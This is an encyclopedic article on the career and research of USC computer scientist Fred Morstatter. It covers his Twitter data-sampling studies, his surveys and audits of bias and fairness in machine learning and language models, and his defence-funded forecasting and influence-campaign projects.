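# Fred Morstatter: career and research on social media, bias and forecasting

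## Training, posts and research programmes

Fred Morstatter is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC). He leads a research team at its Information Sciences Institute (ISI), which is funded largely through sponsored projects. He studies what computers can learn about people from the traces they leave online, on subjects ranging from Twitter samples and cyberbullying to cryptocurrency fraud and the forecasting of protests. Much of this work supports one of three positions that he and his co-authors hold: that samples of social media data mislead researchers who do not check them, that bias in AI systems has traceable sources and measurable effects, and that people and machines forecast better together than people do alone.

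Morstatter published nearly all of his research with co-authors. The publication list on his USC Information Sciences Institute page runs from 2010 to 2023 and includes only two papers under his name alone, both from 2016 and both about biased social media data.

### Arizona State University, 2009 to 2017

Morstatter took his undergraduate and doctoral degrees at Arizona State University (ASU), where the computer scientist Huan Liu supervised him from his undergraduate years on. ASU's *Students* (2025), a list of the people Liu has supervised, shows that Morstatter worked on feature selection from autumn 2009 to spring 2011. In machine learning, feature selection means choosing, from what may be thousands of measured variables, the few that help a model predict, and discarding the others. In text, each distinct word can count as a variable, so even a modest collection of documents has far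 more variables than a model can use well. Morstatter's first listed paper, written in 2010 with Liu and four others, is about a repository that ASU set up for feature selection research. A second, in 2011, applies feature selection to sorting texts into categories.

Liu still teaches at ASU as a Regents Professor. According to Arizona State University's *Huan Liu*, he works on data mining (the search for patterns in large datasets), feature selection and the study of social media, and he won the 2022 Innovation Award of SIGKDD, the main professional society for data mining. His laboratory has ten to twelve doctoral students at a time, and ASU News' *Students' fresh perspectives lead ASU researcher to success* (2019) attributes his success to his habit of letting them guide the lab's work. That may be how Morstatter, who arrived to work on feature selection, came to write a dissertation about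 Twitter. He and Liu have kept working together, and Liu's ASU publication list includes a 2026 paper with Morstatter on data generated by language models.

Morstatter turned to social media in 2012, with a tool for navigating Twitter and an article on how researchers might share social media data. Liu's group, the Data Mining and Machine Learning Lab, was then building software for disaster response. People caught in a flood or a storm post what they see, but first responders had no good way to collect and interpret those posts. The lab built TweetTracker and TweetXplorer for this purpose. It reports that more than 200 organisations have used its systems, and that the systems helped responders during Hurricane Sandy and Typhoon Haiyan. Morstatter was the first author of the 2013 TweetXplorer paper.

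If Twitter supplies a skewed selection of posts, software of this kind will produce a skewed map of where people need help, and nobody looking at the map can tell. In the same year as the TweetXplorer paper, Morstatter, Liu and two colleagues published a comparison of Twitter's free data feed with the complete one that the company sold. This began the research on sampling that the first of the three positions represents.

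His dissertation, *Discovering and Mitigating Social Data Bias* (June 2017), brought these concerns together. It argues that the data researchers collect from a social media site seldom represent what happens on the site, and represent human activity in general even less well. Studies that use such data inherit both errors, however careful the analysis.

To address the gap between dataset and site, Morstatter compared the collected data with other sources to find where they diverge, and designed a collection method that keeps the bias small from the start. To address the gap between site and society, he developed methods to detect bots, which are automated accounts, and shills, who promote something while posing as ordinary users. Removing those accounts should make the remaining population look more like the real one. The last part covers perceptual bias, the distortion introduced when people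 interpret the data, and computational ways to reduce it.

The work on bots and shills can close only part of the second gap, because removing false accounts does not add the people who never joined the site or who read without posting. The dissertation therefore claims only that the patterns researchers extract become more representative.

### The Information Sciences Institute, from 2017

Morstatter joined USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in July 2017. That autumn he was one of 21 US students and postdoctoral researchers sponsored to attend the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a week-long meeting of young researchers with prizewinners in mathematics and computer science (ISI, *ISI Computer Scientist Participates in Heidelberg Laureate Forum*, 2017).

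Morstatter had first wanted an ordinary faculty post. University departments hire largely to meet teaching needs, and a professor usually runs a small group of students on moderate grants. At ISI, full-time research staff work alongside students on projects that outside sponsors commission, often for several years and with partners at other institutions. Morstatter told USC Information Sciences Institute's *ISI Spotlight* (2019) that he chose ISI for its mixture of academia and industry, and above all because it could carry out much larger projects than a traditional academic institution could. His example was the geopolitical forecasting project he was then working on. Mayank Kejriwal, who had joined a year before him, also named the very big projects as an attraction in an *ISI Spotlight* interview four months later.

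In the same interview, Morstatter said that most areas of computer science rest on applied mathematics, and someone who builds an algorithm can know that it will work. An algorithm about society, he said, may fail in testing for reasons its builder did not anticipate, usually ones "grounded in human behavior". He works with social scientists because he believes that anyone who wants to predict what a society will do has to understand how people operate and interact.

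The remark fits some of his results better than others. Bots and shills are a matter of human behaviour, since somebody deploys them for a purpose. A skewed data feed, however, comes from a company's technical and commercial decisions about what to release, and a researcher who understood Twitter's users perfectly could still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Forecasting is also limited by the available data. Morstatter told the interviewer that his team did best on quantitative questions, such as the number of protests in a country between two dates, because large datasets of political events exist for them. Predicting whether a government will release a particular prisoner by a given day is harder because no dataset of such cases exists, so the team had to build models that drew on other events in the country.

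Morstatter's title in 2019 was computer scientist. By May 2024, the USC Information Sciences Institute (ISI) listed him in its *ISI Directory* as research assistant professor of computer science, principal scientist and associate director of USC's data science programme. By August 2026, ISI's *Fred Morstatter* listed him as research associate professor. If ISI kept both entries up to date, he was promoted between those two dates; the dates of his earlier promotions are less clear. Research professorships are outside the usual teaching and tenure track, but he does work with students. He advised student data science projects in seven semesters between autumn 2019 and spring 2023, according to DataFirst's *Fred Morstatter*, and he supervises doctoral students. One of them, Abel Salinas, has measured bias in large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict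 and produce text.

Morstatter has worked repeatedly with two senior colleagues at ISI. One is Aram Galstyan, who has a doctorate in physics from the University of Utah. His research combines machine learning with information theory and statistical physics, and its applications include forecasting and the social sciences. Galstyan is a coauthor of at least eighteen papers on Morstatter's publication list, including a widely used survey of bias in machine learning and most of the early work on forecasting. He once directed ISI's Artificial Intelligence Division, a post that the anthropologist Adam Russell held by January 2024. An undated ISI profile lists Galstyan as research director of the institute's data science and machine learning group.

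Kristina Lerman also trained as a physicist. She studies how algorithms and platforms shape what people see, whom they pay attention to and how they feel. With Morstatter, she has written on partisanship in online discussions of COVID-19 and on gendered patterns of citation among elite scientists. She is now at Indiana University's Luddy School of Informatics, Computing and Engineering after 27 years at USC, most recently as a senior principal scientist at ISI, according to Indiana's *Kristina Lerman*. ISI still listed her among its research leaders in May 2024. The *Annual Report* (2026) of Indiana's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) includes her in its faculty news for 2025–2026.

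### Work for DARPA and IARPA

DARPA, which funds research for the US Department of Defense, and IARPA, its counterpart for the US intelligence community, fund most of the large projects that drew Morstatter to ISI. Both agencies work mainly through time-limited programmes, paying several outside teams to pursue each programme's stated goal. Morstatter was among the key personnel on ISI's team in IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), which tested systems that combine human judgment with machine predictions against human forecasters alone.

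His most senior role is principal investigator for ISI's part of DARPA's Habitus programme. The ISI project is called VENICE, for Verifying Implicit Cultural Models. It is based on the idea that people guide their actions by a mental model, an understanding of how their surroundings work that they may never have put into words. For example, if a farmer expects a certain official to ask for a bribe, an outsider who knows this can better predict what the farmer will do. The team combines computational tools with surveys to uncover such models in remote regions of the world.

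VENICE followed Understanding Group Biases, another DARPA project at ISI. The earlier project aimed to do "big ethnography" by applying machine learning to huge amounts of web text, instead of spending years in the field as an anthropologist would. VENICE adds surveys. Whether or not this was the team's reason, surveys are useful because people in remote places write little on the web, so a model of their culture built from web text would mostly reflect what others have written about them. Morstatter's dissertation dealt with the same sampling problem in another setting.

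The USC Information Sciences Institute also says in a short profile, *Fred Morstatter*, that Morstatter's work extends to forecasts of insurgency in Mozambique. The subject is close to that of Habitus, but the profile gives no figures for the forecasts' accuracy, so it is weak evidence that cultural models improve prediction.

Morstatter is a co-principal investigator for ISI's part of INCAS (Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking), a DARPA programme to develop tools that help analysts detect and follow online campaigns by foreign states and others to sway a population. In a seminar for CINA, a research centre at George Mason University, he argued that accounts that work hard to spread misinformation repeat themselves, which allows software to find them. He also said that how polarised people already are affects how susceptible they are. Campaigns can make their accounts harder to find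 this way by varying the accounts' wording and timing, which LLMs have made easier.

Morstatter is again a co-principal investigator on SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which applies the same methods to scientific research. Many published findings in psychology and the other social sciences do not hold up when somebody repeats the study, and repeating every study would cost far too much. DARPA therefore asked for automated tools that would score how much confidence each claim deserves, to be judged against human predictions and actual replications. Morstatter and a large group of other researchers described the programme in a 2021 paper. In 2022 he, Kexuan Sun and others at ISI published a related method that assesses papers using knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items.

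In PODIUM, a DARPA project, conversational agents join heated online discussions and try to steer them towards constructive exchange. The Office of Naval Research funds work on crowd forecasting in very large organisations, using LLMs to help train the forecasters, and the Air Force funds a study of how online activity spills over into unrest offline. All seven current and past projects listed on his page have a military or intelligence sponsor. This helps explain why so much of the research concerns instability abroad, influence campaigns and events with specific dates, although the papers on bias have little obvious military use.

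### Public statements on AI and regulation

Morstatter has commented on AI policy only occasionally. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles for automated systems (Axios, *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field*, 2022). He told dot.LA, a news site on technology in Los Angeles, that the name was "grandiose" because the document was not a law and could not bring real legal change. But he welcomed the attention to algorithmic bias and fairness, and noted that IBM had proposed similar rules a year earlier. In the same article, Lerman called regulation overdue and expected little to change at technology companies until new laws made it possible to prosecute those that broke them.

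Those interviewed preferred a New York City law, then about to take effect, that requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and fines those that do not comply. Cornell University researchers looked at 391 employers in the city in January 2024 and found audit results from only 18, according to SHRM, a human resources association. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the figure suggests that legal force, which Morstatter found missing in the White House document, does little without enforcement.

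He returned to the subject that same month in an interview with Russell. He argued that explainable AI (systems whose decisions people can follow) could calm worries about bias and misuse, as Moothedath reported in *We answer questions that companies are not brave enough to answer* (2024). He also warned that the field was repeating past mistakes and called for action to prevent more.

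## Research on social media data and what it leaves out

Morstatter and his co-authors argue that nobody should treat a platform's data sample as representative of the platform, let alone the public, until someone has tested it. They made this case using Twitter, which shared data more freely than other large platforms and became a standard source for research. *Variation across Scales* (Wu, Rizoiu and Xie, 2020) found that 82 of the 265 full papers accepted by one leading social media conference from 2015 to 2019 used Twitter data.

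Many researchers collected tweets through Twitter's Streaming API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program requests data from another. A researcher supplied keywords, user names or map coordinates, and Twitter sent back matching tweets for free as people posted them, up to 1% of all tweets being posted at that moment.

Suppose the cap is 2 million tweets a day. If 1 million tweets match the query, the researcher gets all of them. If 5 million match, the researcher gets 40%, and if 10 million match, 20%. The share falls as the topic grows, so the data are least complete during the events that people most want to study. The cap also falls when overall traffic does, for example over a holiday.

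Losing tweets need not do much harm if the loss is random. A random 40% of 5 million tweets is still 2 million, enough to find the most popular hashtags. But Twitter did not publish how it chose which tweets to send, so researchers could not tell whether the choice was random.

### The capped feed against the complete one

In *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (2013), Morstatter and Liu tested this with Jürgen Pfeffer and Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University. They ran the same query simultaneously on the Streaming API and the Firehose, the complete feed of public tweets, which most researchers could not afford. The query, about Syria, combined hashtags such as #syria, #assad and #homs with the account @SyrianRevo and a rectangle of map coordinates around the country.

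Between 14 December 2011 and 10 January 2012, the Streaming API returned 528,592 tweets and the Firehose returned 1,280,344. The Streaming API's daily coverage of the Firehose averaged 43.5%, and it dropped when the number of matching tweets spiked.

The team picked five days with different levels of coverage to test whether the Streaming data was biased or only incomplete. For each day, they drew 100 random samples from the Firehose, each as large as that day's Streaming data. If Twitter was choosing tweets at random, its selection should have represented the Firehose about as well as these samples did.

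The Streaming data reproduced the true ranking of hashtags for long lists. For the top ten, the random samples matched the true ranking closely, while the Streaming data were erratic and on some days were closer to the reverse of it. The team also compared the topics of conversation in each source using latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. On four of the five days, the topics in the random samples were significantly closer to those in the Firehose than the topics in the Streaming data were.

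The team also mapped who retweeted whom. From one day's Streaming data, they could identify an average of 53 of the 100 users whom the most people retweeted that day, with a range of 36 to 82. Pooling all 28 days raised the figure to 73 but did not help with the top ten, of whom they identified about four either way. The team did not run the network analysis on random samples, so missing tweets alone may explain these errors.

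The sample included 16,739 of the 18,579 geotagged tweets, which carry a location, or 90%. The authors attribute this to the map rectangle in their query, since coverage outside it was only 39%. This high coverage helps anyone who maps a region this way. However, geotagged tweets made up 3.2% of the sample but only 1.5% of the Firehose, so their share of the sample was about twice what it should have been.

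These findings come from one topic over four weeks, and Morstatter and his colleagues wanted to repeat the comparison on disasters, protests and elections. Even so, they showed that researchers could not assume the sample was random.

### Checking a sample without the Firehose

Few researchers could afford to repeat the test, so Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014), in *When is it Biased?*, looked for a free source of comparison. They chose another Twitter feed, the Sample API, which took no query and returned 1% of all tweets, supposedly at random. They checked it against four hours of complete data on Syria from August 2013 and found that its hashtag rankings were mostly like those of a random sample.

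The Sample API was too small to replace the Streaming API. If a query matches 10% of all tweets, filtering the Sample API leaves 0.1% of Twitter's traffic, while the Streaming API delivers 1%. Morstatter and his co-authors kept the Streaming API and used the Sample API to find the hours when the Streaming API's data was biased.

Their method counts the tweets containing one hashtag in each time period in both feeds. It converts each count to a standard score, (count − mean) / standard deviation, so that feeds of different sizes can be compared. It then resamples the Sample API data 100 times, a technique called bootstrapping, to estimate how much each score would vary by chance. The method treats a period as biased if the Streaming score lies more than three standard deviations from the resampled average. For #believemovie on 5 August 2013, it showed that the Streaming API had understated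 one spike in the morning and exaggerated two later that day.

A researcher could then drop the biased periods, buy complete data only for those periods, or bring in other sources such as blogs. The method fails for rare hashtags, because a 1% sample often contains none of their tweets. The paper's answer is that a query on a small topic will seldom reach the cap, but this does not help with a rare hashtag inside a broad query, since the cap applies to the whole query.

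A larger difficulty is that the method requires the Sample API to be random. In *Can One Tamper with the Sample API?*, Morstatter, Dani and colleagues warned that bots and spammers could contaminate it. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter (2018) showed by experiment in *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* that people could get their own tweets into the sample at far more than the promised 1% rate, enough to distort how prominent a topic looked. Automated accounts could also skew the sample by accident, with some appearing too often and others not at all. The three concluded that researchers should not treat the samples as random.

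This weakens the 2014 method, because when the two feeds disagree, a researcher knows that something is wrong but not which feed is at fault. *Twitter's tampered samples* (2019), BioMed Central's summary of the work, calls for platforms to disclose how they sample and to work more closely with researchers.

### When a biased sample is good enough

Researchers disagree about how much these flaws matter for a given question. Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the flaws often matter little. They rebuilt a complete stream without buying the Firehose by splitting one large query into eight smaller ones, nearly all of which stayed under the cap. Over two weeks in October 2019, they collected 114.5 million tweets containing words linked to cyberbullying, while a single query returned 60.4 million, or 53%.

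The missing tweets were not a random selection, since coverage ranged from 41% to 78% depending on the hour. A simple model that ignored this variation still estimated the share of missing users well. If each tweet is included with probability p, a user who posts n tweets is missing from the data with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 53% coverage, 47% of users who post once are missing, but only about 2% of those who post five times. Based on the sample alone, the model's estimate of the share of missing users was 26.1%, compared with a true share of 26.0%. Twitter also sent accurate notices of how many tweets it was withholding, so researchers could calculate their coverage from those.

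Sampling distorted networks and chains of retweets much more. When Wu and colleagues grouped users and hashtags into six communities, only three kept their structure in the sample. The complete data contained 99,952 tweets with at least 50 retweets each. The sample contained 29,577 of these chains, all with retweets missing, and the median time between retweets rose from 23 seconds to 106. Researchers can correct counts for missing tweets, but a missing tweet can also remove the only link between two people.

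Counts and averages therefore often remain accurate in a sample, while conclusions about who influences whom need much better data. Even for counts, one test is not conclusive, since Morstatter and colleagues had found the top hashtags unreliable in 2011, on a different topic and an earlier version of Twitter's system.

Twitter later opened an Academic API, which let approved researchers search its whole archive. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues, 2022) compared the API's results with those of a paid service, and its title answers the question asked in 2013.

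The Academic API also allowed a team that included Morstatter to collect an entire day of Twitter, the 24 hours from 15:00 UTC on 20 September 2022 (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023, *Just Another Day on Twitter*). The team divided the day into 86,400 one-second tasks and collected each second's tweets ten minutes later, using 80 researchers' access to keep up. They collected 374.9 million tweets from 40.2 million accounts.

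This data had no sampling bias to correct, but it still did not resemble the public. About 175,000 accounts, or 0.44% of active accounts, wrote half of the tweets. Software rated nearly 20% of active accounts as probable bots, though researchers dispute how well such software works. Politics accounted for 4.7% of uses of the 500 most common hashtags, the protests then under way in Iran for another 16.6%, and celebrities and sex for about a quarter each. Only 0.5% of tweets carried a location, and people who read without posting do not appear in the data.

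One day of data cannot represent a year, and the Iranian protests made this day unusual. But the heavy skew towards a few accounts is strong evidence for the second half of the position, that posts on a platform do not represent the public, however well they are sampled.

### Two studies of COVID-19 on Twitter

Morstatter has also used Twitter data to draw conclusions about people. Two of his papers that do so, written with Kristina Lerman and Ashwin Rao of USC, use a set of tweets about COVID-19 described in *Tracking Social Media Discourse About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Lerman and Ferrara, 2020). Chen and colleagues collected the tweets mainly through the Streaming API. They acknowledge its 1% cap, citing the 2013 comparison, and list other flaws, including mostly English keywords and a 31-hour gap in February 2020. Between 10 April and 8 May, their collection grew by about 7 million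 tweets every week, with hardly any variation. Public conversation is seldom so steady, which suggests that either Twitter's cap or the team's own connection was limiting the collection.

For *Political Partisanship and Antiscience Attitudes in Online Discussions About COVID-19*, Rao, Morstatter and colleagues (2021) started with 115 million of these tweets, posted between 21 January and 1 May 2020. They kept 27 million from 2.4 million users they could place in a US state. They scored users by the websites those users linked to, using published ratings of each site as liberal or conservative, moderate or hardline, and proscience or antiscience. Only 18,700 users, 0.8% of the total, had shared enough rated links. The team trained a model on the text of those users' tweets and used it to classify the other users.

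Conservatives were more likely to share antiscience sources, and political moderates tended to be proscience. The share of proscience moderates among active users grew over the period. States with more antiscience conservatives among their Twitter users had more COVID-19 cases.

The team measured the model's accuracy, between 90% and 95%, on users from the top and bottom 30% of the scores, who had clear positions and shared links often. That accuracy may not hold for most of the 2.4 million users, who had shared few rated links or none. Nobody checked the model's labels for them against an independent measure.

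Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, extended the data to July 2020 and studied what people saw as well as what they shared. Twitter did not reveal what appeared on each user's screen, so they estimated it from the posts of every account the user had retweeted. Filtering left about 350,000 US users. The correlation between what users shared and what they saw was 0.61 for political slant and 0.50 for factual reliability, where 1 would be a perfect match. Users who shared unreliable sources posted more than others but were retweeted less.

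The paper calls the link between conservative and unreliable sources strong, but the correlation is only −0.198. Squared, that is about 0.04, so political slant accounts for about 4% of the variation in reliability. With so many users, even a weak relationship is statistically significant. Conservatives may well have shared more misinformation on average, as the paper found, but that average is a poor guide to what any particular conservative shared.

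Neither paper fully meets the standard set by Morstatter's sampling research, because neither estimates what share of the relevant tweets its data included, though Wu and colleagues had by then published an easy way to do so. The averages of what each user shared are probably the safest results, since missing tweets mostly add noise to them. The measure of what people saw is riskier because it depends on a retweet network, though pooling everything the retweeted accounts had posted reduced the risk.

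The growth in proscience moderates is the result most open to doubt. Chen and colleagues added keywords as the pandemic went on, including "SocialDistancing" and "flatten the curve" in mid-March, and proscience users favoured phrases like these. Some of the growth may therefore come from the added keywords. Rerunning the analysis with only the original keywords would help show how much.

The 2021 paper acknowledges that the users may not represent the public. A later study of the United States and Canada, *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic*, checked how representative its Twitter users were by comparing them with census data and election results.

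Newer evidence also supports the partisan difference. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes, a system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections to posts. Republicans' posts drew 2.3 times as many of these notes as Democrats' posts. Because a note needs agreement from users with diverse views, the result does not depend on professional ratings of websites. This makes it less likely that biased ratings produced the earlier finding, although the newer study also describes only people who post on the platform.

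### Access to platform data since 2023

The feeds used in these studies are no longer available. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that the need for independent evidence has since outgrown researchers' ability to get it.

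The change also makes the older work harder to check. Twitter's terms barred researchers from publishing the text of tweets, so both the COVID-19 collection and the 24-hour dataset are public only as lists of tweet IDs. To read the tweets, researchers have to request them from the platform. Pfeffer and colleagues foresaw the problem and invited other researchers to work with them on the team's copy.

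Researchers now have another way to get data in the European Union, where Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to give them access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller, describes the rule as helpful but imperfect. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services under the Act's stricter rules for large services, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

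X has been slow to comply. The Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Act's transparency rules, and the US government has since said it will join the effort to overturn the fine, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to make its advertising more transparent and widen researchers' access to public data. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan, according to TeleSíntese's *X, de Elon Musk, se curva à Lei de Serviços Digitais europeia* (2026). X will still supply the data, and anyone repeating the 2013 test will need a second, complete source to compare X's data with.

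## Research on bias in AI systems

Morstatter and his co-authors argue that bias enters AI systems through their data, their algorithms and the people who use them. They say researchers can name and measure each source, and that the right remedy depends on the source. For example, a skewed sample of tweets is a data problem that a better algorithm alone will not fix.

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, gives the fullest account of this position. All five authors were at ISI, DARPA funded the work, and ACM Computing Surveys published it in 2021. The survey defines fairness in decisions as the absence of prejudice or favouritism towards people because of traits they were born with or acquired.

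### How bias moves between data, algorithms and users

The survey places 19 types of bias on a loop in which data shape what an algorithm learns, its output shapes what users do, and users' behaviour becomes new data. For example, people click mostly on a search engine's top results. The engine treats those clicks as a sign of what people want and keeps the same results at the top, so their popularity partly reflects their position.

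Some biases come from the data an algorithm uses. One is measurement bias, as in COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS treats arrests among a defendant's friends and family as a sign of risk, but police watch minority communities more closely and so make more arrests there, which makes arrests a poor measure of how dangerous someone is. Representation bias comes from whom or what the data include. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, draws heavily on Western countries. Historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data. In 2018, when women ran only 5% of Fortune 500 companies, an image search for chief executives returned few women.

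These examples need different remedies. More pictures from Africa and Asia would improve ImageNet, but more arrest records would not improve COMPAS, because they would be distorted in the same way. Even a perfect sample of chief executives would contain few women, so somebody has to decide whether search results should reflect that proportion.

The survey describes technical remedies that alter the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. Which of these developers can use depends on what they have access to. A company that buys a finished model can usually adjust only its outputs, even if it knows the bias came from the training data.

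Mehrabi and colleagues also cite Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who argued that many methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words, only hid the bias.

### Definitions of fairness that conflict

To measure unfairness, researchers need a fairness definition, a formal condition that a system's outputs must meet. The survey lists ten such definitions. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would repay and Ŷ = 1 if the model approves the loan, and let A be the applicant's group, 0 or 1.

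- **Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- **Equal opportunity** requires equal approval rates among people who would repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).
- **Test fairness**, or calibration, requires a score S to mean the same thing in both groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) for every score s.

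Now suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved and would not repay | 4 | 7 |
| Total approved | 52 | 31 |

The model meets equal opportunity, since it approves 80% of good borrowers in both groups. It fails demographic parity, because it approves 52% of one group and 31% of the other. If its decision counts as the score, it also fails test fairness, because 92% of approved applicants in group 0 would repay (48 of 52), compared with 77% in group 1 (24 of 31).

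The bank could reach demographic parity by approving 52 people in group 1. But only 30 people in that group would repay, so at least 22 of the loans would end in default, which could damage the borrowers' credit records. The survey cites Liu and colleagues (2018), who showed that fairness conditions can, over time, harm the groups they are meant to help.

The conflict extends beyond this example. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) proved that calibration and equal treatment of the positive and negative classes can hold together only in special cases, such as when both groups have the same repayment rate or the model makes no mistakes. Anyone who calls a system unfair because of a gap on one measure must therefore also argue that the measure is the right one for the decision. Mehrabi and colleagues list a unified definition of fairness as an open problem and hope it would help with the incompatibility.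 Such a definition could not make all the conditions hold at once, but it could help developers decide which one to give up.

### Women's names and deliberate bias

Named entity recognition software marks the people, places and organisations mentioned in a text. In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (2019), Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues tested whether it recognises women's names as well as men's. They put the names given to US babies from 1880 to 2018 into nine templates, including "[name] is a person", and tested five models: Flair, CoreNLP and three sizes of spaCy.

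The study's main measure was the share of babies of each sex, in each year, whose names a model failed to label as a person. On the "is a person" template, every model had a higher error rate for girls. Flair labelled Charlotte, a name given to 12,940 American girls in 2018, as a place. The most common boys' name it got wrong was Christian, given to 6,509 boys.

The researchers used statistical parity as their definition of fairness, but equal opportunity gives the same result because every name in the test belongs to a person. For the same reason, a difference in how many of the names belong to people cannot explain the gap between women and men.

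The cause of the gap is less certain. In two datasets widely used to train such models, 42% of the distinct names were female, compared with 62% in the birth records. This fits the survey's account of representation bias, but the team did not test whether retraining a model on balanced names would close the gap. Several of the missed names, including Charlotte, Victoria, Madison and Sydney, are also city names. If more girls than boys have place names, part of the gap would remain even with balanced data.

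Software updates sometimes made the problem worse. When spaCy's medium model moved from version 2.0 to 2.1, its error rate rose about twice as much for female names as for male ones. A new version of CoreNLP labelled more names, but often wrongly. For example, it tagged "June" as a date, where the earlier version had given it no label. The team called this "version bias" and treated it as a separate source of bias.

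Attackers can also introduce bias on purpose by tampering with a model's training data. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) studied such attacks in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. An attacker might want to discredit a government system or tilt loan decisions in their own favour. In tests on three public datasets, covering credit, reoffending and drug use, the team showed that attacks could widen gaps between men and women in both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Earlier attacks designed to reduce accuracy were poorly suited to making models less fair, so developers have reason to test fairness separately from accuracy.

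### Job recommendations from language models

After auditing labels, the team turned to the advice that LLMs give. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), Salinas, Shah and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo, which then ran ChatGPT, and Meta's LLaMA 65B to suggest jobs and salaries for a friend who had just been laid off in the United States. The prompts gave the friend's gender through pronouns and implied nationality by saying that the friend might have to return to a particular country. The team used three wordings and collected 50 answers for each combination of wording, gender and country.

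The test covered 19 foreign countries and a baseline that named no country. The team had asked ChatGPT for a list of common nationalities, which included no African countries. Since the prompts contained no information about skills, the researchers reasoned that a fair model would give every group about the same recommendations, a standard called statistical parity.

Mexico stood out. In two of the three wordings, ChatGPT suggested software and engineering jobs in more than 90% of answers for every other country. For Mexicans the figure was below 15% in all three. The median salaries, in thousands of dollars, show a similar gap:

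| Country named | ChatGPT, men | ChatGPT, women | LLaMA, men | LLaMA, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 45 | 59 | 56 |
| Mexico | 30 | 29 | 45 | 43 |
| India | 88 | 93 | 80 | 77 |
| Germany | 92 | 98 | 68 | 53 |
| Japan | 87 | 85 | 58 | 60 |

In the first row, where no country was named, ChatGPT's salaries were nearly as low as for Mexico, so naming almost any other country raised them. One possible reason is that a foreigner who must leave after losing a job is probably on a work visa, which often goes to skilled workers. That might explain the high salaries for 18 countries, but not why ChatGPT treated Mexico differently. Salinas and colleagues point to past discrimination against Mexican Americans and hostile media coverage, which may have influenced the models through their training data, but they did not test this explanation.

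The prompts that named a country differed only in the country, while the baseline differed from them by several words. Comparisons between countries are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the baseline.

Gender had a smaller effect. ChatGPT was over 20 percentage points more likely to suggest driving, warehouse and labouring work to men in two of the three wordings. LLaMA's largest gender gap for any type of job was under 10 points. ChatGPT's split of jobs between men and women often followed US labour statistics for 2021, but it suggested almost equal salaries for both sexes within the same job, so it understated the real pay gap.

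### Small changes to a prompt

The results of this kind of audit depend on how the prompt is worded. ChatGPT's chance of suggesting a given type of job varied across the three wordings, with an average standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. The gap for Mexican workers is far larger than that, but smaller gaps might disappear with a fourth wording.

In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) measured how sensitive language models are to changes in a prompt. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and three sizes of Llama 2 11 tasks, such as judging whether a comment was toxic, a tweet was sarcastic or a sentence was grammatical. Each model made 11,000 predictions for each version of the prompt. They turned off random variation as far as the settings allowed, so that differences would come from the prompt.

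Specifying an output format, such as a Python list or XML, changed at least 10% of the answers. Adding a single space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's answers, or about 5%. But its accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%, because nearly as many answers became right as became wrong.

A researcher measuring the share of toxic comments in a large collection may get almost the same total with or without stray spaces, but a person whose comment a moderator removes because of one has a reason to object.

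Format had larger effects on accuracy. ChatGPT scored 79.6% with no set format, 74.4% with XML and 73.2% with CSV. Offering a $10 tip raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 41.8% to 52.6% but lowered the largest model's from 65.0% to 61.0%. Larger models generally changed fewer answers. The best simple remedy was to ask in several formats and take the most common answer, which gave ChatGPT 79.9%.

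The team could not explain which answers would change. They had expected the models to change their answers on comments that human judges disagreed about, but the correlations were weak and differed between models.

### Text and data written by language models

LLMs now also affect the data that future models and social scientists will learn from, which completes the loop described in the survey. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, including Morstatter, studied more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026.

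They first followed Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts over several years. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, writing complexity varied less in all three. This alone does not show that ChatGPT caused the change. The abstracts had already been growing more alike before its release, and in the news articles the amount of AI-written text did not predict the decline in variation.

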